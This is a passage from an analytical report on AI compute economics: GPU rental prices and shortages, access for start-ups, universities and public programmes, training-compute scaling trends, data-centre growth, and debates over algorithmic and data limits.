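| April 2026 | $2.64 | No index or contract length given | BCG |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |
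| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate | EconoTimes |

The figures in this table come from sources that use different methods, so they shouldn't be read as one continuous series. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about fixed-length contracts, and it also arranges some deals and sells the more detailed data. Ornn and Silicon Data rely on short-term prices from smaller neoclouds and don't see the contracts between the biggest companies, as Semafor points out. On 1 December, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US prices for four Nvidia chips, but these cover only on-demand and interruptible rental, so they will mainly help small renters.

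In November the market for Blackwell chips seemed to split by cluster size. SpaceX reportedly cut its short-term price for small clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which matched what large customers were paying. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising, sometimes sharply, for large clusters built for training. As a seller, he has an obvious interest in saying that rents for large clusters are rising. But if he's right, the hardware for a GPT-3-sized run is getting cheaper to rent, while the 6,400 GPUs needed for a GPT-4-sized run are getting more expensive.

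Still, price alone hasn't closed the market to outsiders. At rental prices from $1.70 to $8, a GPT-3-sized training run costs between about $0.4 million and $1.7 million. Developers who could afford the run at the lowest price could often afford it at the highest.

### When there is nothing to rent

A renter also has to find someone with free GPUs, and in early 2026 that was often the harder part. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers would not give up the machines they were renting, even after price increases. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. The small company from the first section, which needed 64 GPUs for a month, could have had the money in March 2026 and still failed to find the chips.

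An advertised price can fail to reflect a shortage like this because on-demand providers usually set a fixed price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, customers first take up the remaining machines while the posted price stays the same. For a while, a newcomer sees an affordable rate for GPUs that nobody can supply. The share of machines in use is therefore a better sign of demand than the posted price.

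New data centres brought limited relief because customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. According to BCG, about 92% of new data-centre capacity has a customer before construction, and the vacancy rate in existing data centres is 1%.

Yet companies barely use a lot of the hardware they hold. BCG cites a finding by the software company Cast AI that some businesses use as little as 5% of the capacity of the GPU clusters they rent or own. The leading AI companies probably use much more of theirs. But a customer who fears being unable to get chips next year has good reason to keep idle ones today, which worsens the shortage for everyone else. SemiAnalysis did find some customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them, so some of this hardware reaches other users.

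Outsiders face disadvantages other than price. According to SemiAnalysis, large AI developers sign contracts of four or five years for tens of thousands of GPUs, while smaller developers mostly take one to three years. Neoclouds tend to prefer the large customers because one such deal replaces dozens of smaller ones, and because they can borrow against a long contract. A start-up that wants 100 GPUs for three months offers neither advantage, even if it pays more per hour.

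In a shortage, sellers can also ask for money up front. SemiAnalysis reports advance payments of more than 20% on long contracts, which used to be unusual. IREN's five-year customer prepaid about 90% of the cost of the GPUs. The claim that renting needs no capital outlay is mostly untrue for a customer like this, which is financing chips it won't own.

Supporters of rental can fairly reply that shortages end. In 2025, customers could choose between neoclouds competing for their business, and high rents give companies a reason to build more. Some hardware held by large customers may also return to the market. According to a SemiAnalysis briefing in November, Anthropic may not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX has started offering capacity to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. If an H200 did as much useful calculation as the H100 in the example, a GPT-4-sized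 run would cost about $69 million at that price. Musk disputes that Anthropic wants less compute, so it's too early to count on those chips.

Even so, renting gives outsiders good access only when hardware is plentiful, because during shortages they compete for whatever the largest customers haven't already reserved.

### Start-ups

In India, GPU rents rose 20–70% over a year and pushed growing AI start-ups into three-year contracts or buying their own chips, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze as falling token costs fail to curb compute bills*. A start-up that signs for three years loses much of the benefit of renting, because it has to pay even if its product fails and can't easily move to better chips.

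Brokers offer a way around this. Ornn finds spare GPUs at neoclouds and data centres and passes them to start-ups that will pay for a short contract. Newcomer reports that competition with the industry's giants for compute creates demand for this service. It also mentions two investors who declined to invest in such companies, partly because they doubted the shortage would last.

Start-ups that only want to use a model are in a better position than those that want to train one. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes GPU rents rising through 2026 while token prices fell sharply. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An outsider could therefore buy more tokens for the same money at the end of the year than at the start, even though training a model had become more expensive.

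But lower token prices don't guarantee lower bills. Mint describes start-ups whose monthly costs keep rising because they use far more tokens than before, especially for agents that run all day. A price war can also end, because someone has to pay for the GPUs behind each answer. Phillips thinks the gap between rising costs and falling prices makes lasting profits unlikely any time soon.

### Universities

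*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that academic-only teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially research on large general-purpose models. More academics were working with models that companies had already trained. One concern the paper raises is that fewer people outside the companies can check claims that depend on training a large model.

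Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *$100K or 100 Days*. They asked academics what hardware they had and then measured how long various models would take to train on it. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. They found that four GPUs could train it in 18 days with a more efficient setup. Those 1,728 GPU-hours would cost about $4,000 even at the H100 rent of $2.35 an hour. Many research grants can cover this, so renting does open up experiments at that scale, although Pythia-1B is very small by current standards.

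More recent figures suggest that the divide has continued to widen among leading models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before.

There are exceptions, and one of the most impressive was trained without rented hardware. In 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of the estimate for GPT-4. On the assumptions of the rental example, renting hardware for the final run would have cost around $10 million. The universities didn't have to pay a cloud company that sum, because they used up to 4,096 GPUs on Alps, a public supercomputer.

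### Public allocation

Several governments are now trying to provide this kind of access more widely. In 2023, a US government task force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers compute and data. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in January 2024, with hardware and credits from public laboratories and companies. In 2025, the foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which develops open models for scientists. That is a large grant for academic research, but Anthropic pays SpaceX about the same amount in rent every day and a half.

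The European Union instead funds public supercomputing centres, which it calls AI factories. The European Commission puts European and national spending on them at €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time, and one of the faster routes offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, worth about $118,000 at $2.35 an hour. That is almost enough to train the model with 3.8 billion parameters, but less than a quarter of what a GPT-3-sized run needs. In 2025 the Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for a handful of much larger sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

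India mostly subsidises rental. In 2024 its government approved about ₹10,372 crore, or roughly $1.25 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission, which includes compute among other things. Private companies supply the GPUs, and approved users pay a reduced rate. In 2025 the government reported a total of about 38,000 GPUs and an average rate of ₹65 an hour, around 75 US cents. That rate is less than a third of the rent in the worked example, though the average includes weaker chips than the H100.

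India also awarded one start-up, Sarvam AI, about 4,000 H100s for six months to build a national language model. At 40% of peak, these would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than the estimate for training GPT-4. Split evenly among 500 research groups, the same award would give each group 8 GPUs. Even with a subsidy, a government with a limited number of chips has to choose between many small projects and one large model.

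## The view that the hardware for the next systems must still be built

India awarded Sarvam AI 4,000 H100s, enough to train a model on GPT-4's scale, but by then xAI had already trained Grok 3 with more than 20 times as much compute. Some people think this pattern will continue, because AI systems have become more capable as developers trained them with more compute. On this view, the most important hardware is always the next, larger cluster, and existing chips are enough only for today's systems. If they are right, outsiders who rent older hardware will only be able to match older systems, while the few companies that can afford to build new clusters will stay ahead.

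The main evidence for this view comes from scaling laws. A language model's errors fall smoothly as its training compute rises, but each improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before. A developer that wants steady progress therefore has to multiply its hardware rather than add a fixed amount each year. Meta's Llama 3 family is a good test case because Meta released eight text-only versions, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, and its methods probably changed little between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses these models to estimate how test scores rise with compute.

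The link between training compute and capabilities is looser across developers, because some use their compute better than others. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying that compute determines them.

### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Many developers don't publish their training compute. If they disclose enough about the model or its hardware, Epoch AI calculates the figure with the formulas from the first section. Otherwise, it usually infers the figure from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could easily change which of two models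 appears to have used more compute, but it matters much less for a 10,000-fold trend.

By mid-2025 they had found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, including these:

| Model | Developer and release | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |
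| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Test scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative, from the likely size of earlier models |

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same amount as the hypothetical run on 160,000 GPUs described earlier.

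The figures for closed models are uncertain. tmychow assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which would be about three times the figure in the table. Epoch AI also says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore fairly well supported up to early 2025, but applying it to 2026 is extrapolation.

Some of the growth in training compute came from longer runs rather than larger clusters. Epoch AI finds that the time spent training leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, probably by 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Developers would then have to expand their clusters faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

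### The largest sites

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. By May 2026 the largest had the power of about 760,000. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Multiplying that rate by the 1.4-fold yearly growth in training time gives about 4.6-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold trend in training compute, although the two trends cover different years.

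The researchers fitted the trend to only ten record-holders, and the estimate for each is uncertain. When they varied the data at random 1,000 times, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. They identify sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and often have to work out a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on its roof or grounds. Later evidence can change the estimates considerably. In June 2026 they ranked Meta's Prometheus site first, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. By November it had dropped out of Epoch AI's top five, even though the fifth site had only about 637,000, so they must have lowered their estimate for Prometheus.

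Colossus 2, in Memphis, now leads in computing capacity with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first by electrical power, with 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, and Colossus 2 second, with 946. Colossus 2 can do more computation with less power because its chips are more efficient.

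*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025), an older and broader study, found slightly slower growth. Among 500 systems built since 2019, the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power use doubled every year. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as universities and public laboratories fell behind. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The study covers only a minority of the world's AI hardware, so these shares are rough.

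The owner of a large site can divide it among several jobs or customers instead of using it as one large training cluster. Colossus 2, for example, serves both its owner and Anthropic. Companies can also link several sites for one training run, though this is still uncommon.

### What a 2028 run would need

The following illustration shows how much of the next few years' hardware is missing if the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025 until January 2028. As before, each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

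Size of the run: 5 × 10²⁶ × 5²·⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Speed of Colossus 2: 1.11 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

Time: 2.8 × 10²⁸ ÷ (4.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Two years is far too long for a training run. Meta's planned Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, would take about seven months. If training compute grew fourfold a year instead, Colossus 2 would take nearly 14 months. Training entirely in an 8-bit number format could roughly halve these times, but most developers would still want a bigger site.

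However, Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 13 days, or one seven times as large in 90 days. A few companies already have sites for a run well beyond the largest one known, so the claim that the next system always needs hardware nobody has built is too strong. The claim is much more plausible for 2028, if training runs keep growing as they did until 2025.

### What the growth costs

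The cost of training the largest models has risen about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. About half the money goes to GPUs and the rest to other hardware and energy. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and at the same growth rate the largest run would cost about $1.2 billion in 2026 and nearly $7 billion in 2028.

These figures include only the share of a cluster's cost assigned to the months of the training run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that all the hardware in the first Colossus cost $7 billion when it had 200,000 chips, about 14 times the cost of training Grok 4.

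Compute has grown faster than its cost partly because calculation has become cheaper. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. But if spending grows 2.4-fold a year and chips improve 1.3-fold, compute grows only about 3.1-fold, not fivefold. Some of the gap may exist because the trends cover different groups of models. Developers have also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit calculation, which is a one-time gain.

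The 30% improvement matters more to an outside developer with a fixed budget, who could buy about 2.2 times as much compute after three years. The largest runs would have grown 125-fold by then if they stayed on trend. Better chips alone would never let that developer catch up, but it may not need to if newer methods get more from the same compute.

### Who has the chips that already exist

The 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been in operation at the end of 2025 were enough, in principle, for about 100 training runs like Grok 4's at once.

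Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total from chipmakers' revenue and analysts' reports, and reports that the true number for most types of chip could be about 1.5 times higher or lower. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. It also compares chips by their rated peak speeds, and a chip with slow memory or poor software may do less useful work than its rating suggests. Still, the total would have to be 100 times too high for the world to lack the chips for one run of this size.

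Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls and any compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that one of China's large new sites, built by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, a training run like Grok 4's would take about six months there.

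The companies that own the chips aren't always the ones using them. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
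| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million. Much of the rest was also in use. Google says about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Other chips run open-weight models or generate images and video. An outsider who wanted 160,000 of these chips would have to persuade an owner to give up a profitable use of them.

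The leading developers, however, can still expand into this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough money to outbid other users or order a larger share of new chips, so their compute can grow faster than the world's. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would reach 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry produces chips.

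This weakens the view that everything depends on new construction, at least for a few years. But it doesn't help outsiders, because each chip the leaders take over becomes unavailable to others.

### What limits new construction

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The more recent rate is very fast for heavy industry, but only half as fast as training runs had been growing.

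One limit is packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI processors and must mount them next to stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon that carries data between the two. Only a few factories can do this precisely enough. In 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that a shortage of packaging capacity, rather than of processors, was holding back the supply of AI chips. TSMC has since greatly expanded its packaging lines. Public figures on its current capacity are mostly analysts' estimates, so it's hard to say how much packaging still limits supply.

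The stacks of memory are also scarce. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory, the type that can feed data to an AI chip quickly enough. Micron says this memory takes about three times as much silicon per unit of storage as ordinary memory, so each AI chip order also reduces the supply for phones and laptops. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026. The fivefold rise in memory prices that SemiAnalysis described is consistent with this shortage. New memory factories take years to build, so supply is unlikely to recover quickly.

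Finished chips then need electricity. New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts is more than San Diego's average demand, and Microsoft plans to have more than twice as much at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI could draw more power than New York City does at its peak.

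Chips are becoming more efficient, but each new record-setting site still needs far more electricity than the last. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, while the record for power has grown about 2.3-fold a year. The amount of calculation per watt at the largest sites has therefore improved by roughly 40% a year.

Getting that electricity to the site can take longer than putting up the buildings. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports that a new high-voltage line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and estimates that about 20% of planned data-centre projects are at risk of delay because of the grid. Some developers generate their own power instead. xAI ran gas turbines next to the first Colossus because the local grid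 couldn't initially supply enough. Installing turbines is quicker than waiting for the grid, but they also have long waiting lists and can lead to disputes over air pollution.

So far, companies have got around these limits by paying more, and construction has continued. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion of capital investments in 2025, 84% more than in 2024, and that $600 billion to $700 billion is projected for 2026. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the 2026 figure at about $725 billion. Not all of this goes on AI, but other companies are building too, and Epoch AI expects global spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

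Financing may also become a limit. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five largest cloud companies would soon invest more than their businesses bring in, which would force them to borrow or use up savings. But in its August study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing probably wouldn't be the first thing to hold back leading developers.

This growth looks much harder to sustain in the longer term. Once the top developers hold most of the world's AI compute, increasing their compute fourfold a year would require total spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. So even if the hardware for the next systems must still be built, it may not be possible to build it at the previous pace.

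### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

GPT-5 is the best-known evidence that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. If a smaller run can produce a better model, the best model won't necessarily come from the largest cluster.

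The explanation is a change in post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found that reinforcement learning during post-training could greatly improve a model's reasoning. By a rough estimate, this let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

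OpenAI could have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training problems and time. It had strong competitors, especially in coding, and chose to release a smaller model sooner.

Other leading models besides GPT-5 also departed from the trend in compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 did. The fivefold trend is based on the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

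Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people were also disappointed with GPT-4.5 and took it as a sign that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. tmychow argues that, judging by the Llama 3 models, GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its extra compute would predict, or slightly better. In tmychow's view, pre-training still worked, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

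People who expect larger runs reply that this saving can't last. Post-training was cheap because it started small. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. Starting from the $2 million in the illustration, it would cost $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, by which time the whole run would cost more than the old one. From then on, increasing post-training would require increasing the entire budget by almost the same proportion. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to end within about a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

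A second reply is that only GPT-5's final run got smaller. This seems stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. A company following the same path would need a smaller cluster for the final run but more hardware overall. That hardware doesn't all have to be in one place, since many experiments can run separately.

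This changes the argument for new construction but doesn't refute it. A developer's total supply of GPUs may matter more than the number it can link for a single run, and companies with billions of dollars to spend still have an advantage in total supply.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but as of October no well-documented public estimate existed of the compute used to train it or any other leading closed model from that year. The prediction about GPT-6 therefore remains untested. Epoch AI also acknowledged that training runs might not return to their old rate of growth, because developers could run short of good pre-training data or suitable problems for post-training, shortages that more chips wouldn't fix.

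## The view that algorithms and data are the tighter constraint

If developers run short of something other than chips, extra hardware will help them less than it has so far. People who expect this make three arguments. Current methods may be unable to produce human-level intelligence, however many chips run them. Useful training data may run out. Knowledge of how to turn chips and data into a strong model may also be scarce.

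Which of these is true matters to someone who rents GPUs. A missing method would hold back everyone, including the owners of the largest clusters. A data shortage would favour companies that own private data or can pay for it. Scarce know-how would hurt outsiders most, because renting a cluster doesn't give them the knowledge needed to train an advanced model.

### LeCun on the limits of language

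Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. He is probably the best-known critic of large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next token. In Paris in September 2026, he called them very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

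LeCun's main reason is that language is much easier to predict than the physical world. Fortune (2026) reports him making this point at Davos in January, and *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports him repeating it in Seoul in October. He accepts that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable. But no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. A few hours is an underestimate. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says its writer had to log 50 supervised hours for a Florida licence, though that is still far less than the training behind any self-driving car.

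LeCun also has a calculation about the amount of data, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* sets out. It compares the text used to train a large model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

Sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes

From this he concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

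The calculation counts raw data rather than useful information. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, while a page of text can summarise years of work. People born blind also grow up to have ordinary adult intelligence, although they have hearing and touch to learn from. Many leading models learn from images and sound as well as text, so an argument against text-only training doesn't fully apply to them.

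A different comparison seems to support LeCun better. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he estimates that a person reading 12 hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through 30 trillion tokens. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that, so a far more efficient way of learning language exists.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen after an action and can therefore plan. His design, JEPA, predicts a simplified description of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. At Meta, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. This result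 is encouraging, but moving objects around a table is still far from human-level intelligence.

World models might not need less hardware either. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun wants to train them on video, audio and scientific data, and that AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. If he is right, companies may have bought their chips for the wrong kind of model, but those chips could still be useful for world models.

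### Chollet on learning new things

François Chollet created the ARC tests, which measure how well people and AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles, and co-founded ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs them. In an interview for Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models hold more knowledge than any person but are very bad at recombining it to make sense of something new. He thinks this weakness comes from the approach itself.

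In the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) claimed that large-scale pre-training had stopped improving true generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike the training data. His evidence was that much larger models scored only slightly higher on the original ARC test. According to The Decoder, he cited scores of about 10% for GPT-4.5 and over 95% for people.

By then, however, developers had found another way to raise scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC test, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute on the puzzles. Larger pre-training runs hadn't solved the problem, but a new training method combined with more compute per question did much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique, the refinement loop, which improves a candidate solution to each puzzle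 step by step. The paper calls it the defining theme of the 2025 competition, in which the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on a harder version of the test.

Many researchers share these doubts. A forum post, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* (2025), cites an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of 475 AI experts. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman expects someone to find a new architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a major retreat, though Altman could believe a better design exists and still think the current one works.

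The survey is from March 2025, so it predates the 2026 models. Its question also leaves open what counts as a current approach. In 2024 developers began using reinforcement learning to train LLMs to reason, but they also kept scaling, so it's unclear whether this was a new method. Critics can always call the latest improvement a new method and supporters can call it scaling, so the argument is testable only if somebody names in advance an ability that current systems won't acquire.

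Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks AI has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". That would probably be the hardest scenario for outsiders, because they would need both new ideas and the machines to test them on.

### How much text there is

The data argument doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text available, and forecast that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they predicted that training datasets would be as large as the whole usable stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

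The revised estimate started with about 250 billion pages in Google's index, multiplied by the average amount of text per page, which gave roughly 500 trillion tokens. It then excluded duplicates and low-quality pages, and adjusted the total upward because developers can train on good text several times. The result was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with an estimated range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

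The date also depends on how developers train their models. Many overtrain them, which means training a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of the training compute. This makes the model cheaper to run but uses up the stock of text sooner. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an expected date of 2028, or as early as 2026 with heavy overtraining.

Some of this has happened as predicted. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion in 2025, or about an eighth of the estimated stock, though other models wrote some of those tokens. If the largest dataset tripled every year from there, it would pass 300 trillion tokens in 2027. But developers have since put more effort into post-training, which may have slowed the growth. The leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets, so it's hard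 for outsiders to tell how close they are to the limit.

They may already have reached it if LeCun's figures are right. He thinks 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet, which is a tenth of the stock in the 2024 estimate. Much of the gap could come from filtering. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li and colleagues collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept about 4 trillion for their best training set. A developer who can use lower-quality text has far more left to train on.

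Website owners are also withdrawing some of the supply of training data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the web addresses behind C4, a widely used training dataset. Within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of its text to AI companies' web crawlers, and at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sites.

Most outsiders, though, would be limited by hardware long before they ran out of text. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb, a free dataset of about 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text. That is nearly as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and training on all of it would take thousands of GPUs.

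### Chips without a recipe

A developer that has the text and the chips must still choose the model's design, the mixture of data, the rewards for post-training and many settings that control how quickly the parameters change. One bad choice can waste a long training run. Experiments on small models help, but some methods that work on them fail on large models.

OpenAI's spending shows how much this knowledge costs. Epoch AI estimates that just under 10% of the company's 2024 research and development compute budget went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate is based on figures OpenAI showed investors, which included $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted the research compute as $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If the period were three years,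 the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to about 8%.

GPT-4.5 accounts for a large part of the uncertainty. Epoch assumes that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values give a total of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere. The rest paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year were projections.

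A follower doesn't have to pay for all this again. Denain and Wu list several ways that know-how spreads, including publications, rumours and studying how a finished model behaves. A company can also train its model on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a follower can then concentrate on the approach most likely to work.

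MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Both produced models that people wanted to use. So someone renting compute can acquire much of the recipe for last year's systems cheaply, but nobody has the recipe for the next system yet. According to Epoch AI, even OpenAI still had to work out how to scale up post-training productively after GPT-5.

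### Training on the same text again

Developers have found several ways to spend compute when they can't get more data. The simplest is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this in about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. They found that repeated text loses its value gradually and fitted this formula:

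Equivalent fresh text = unique text × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−repeats ÷ 15.4))]

The number of repeats excludes the first pass, so four passes count as three repeats.

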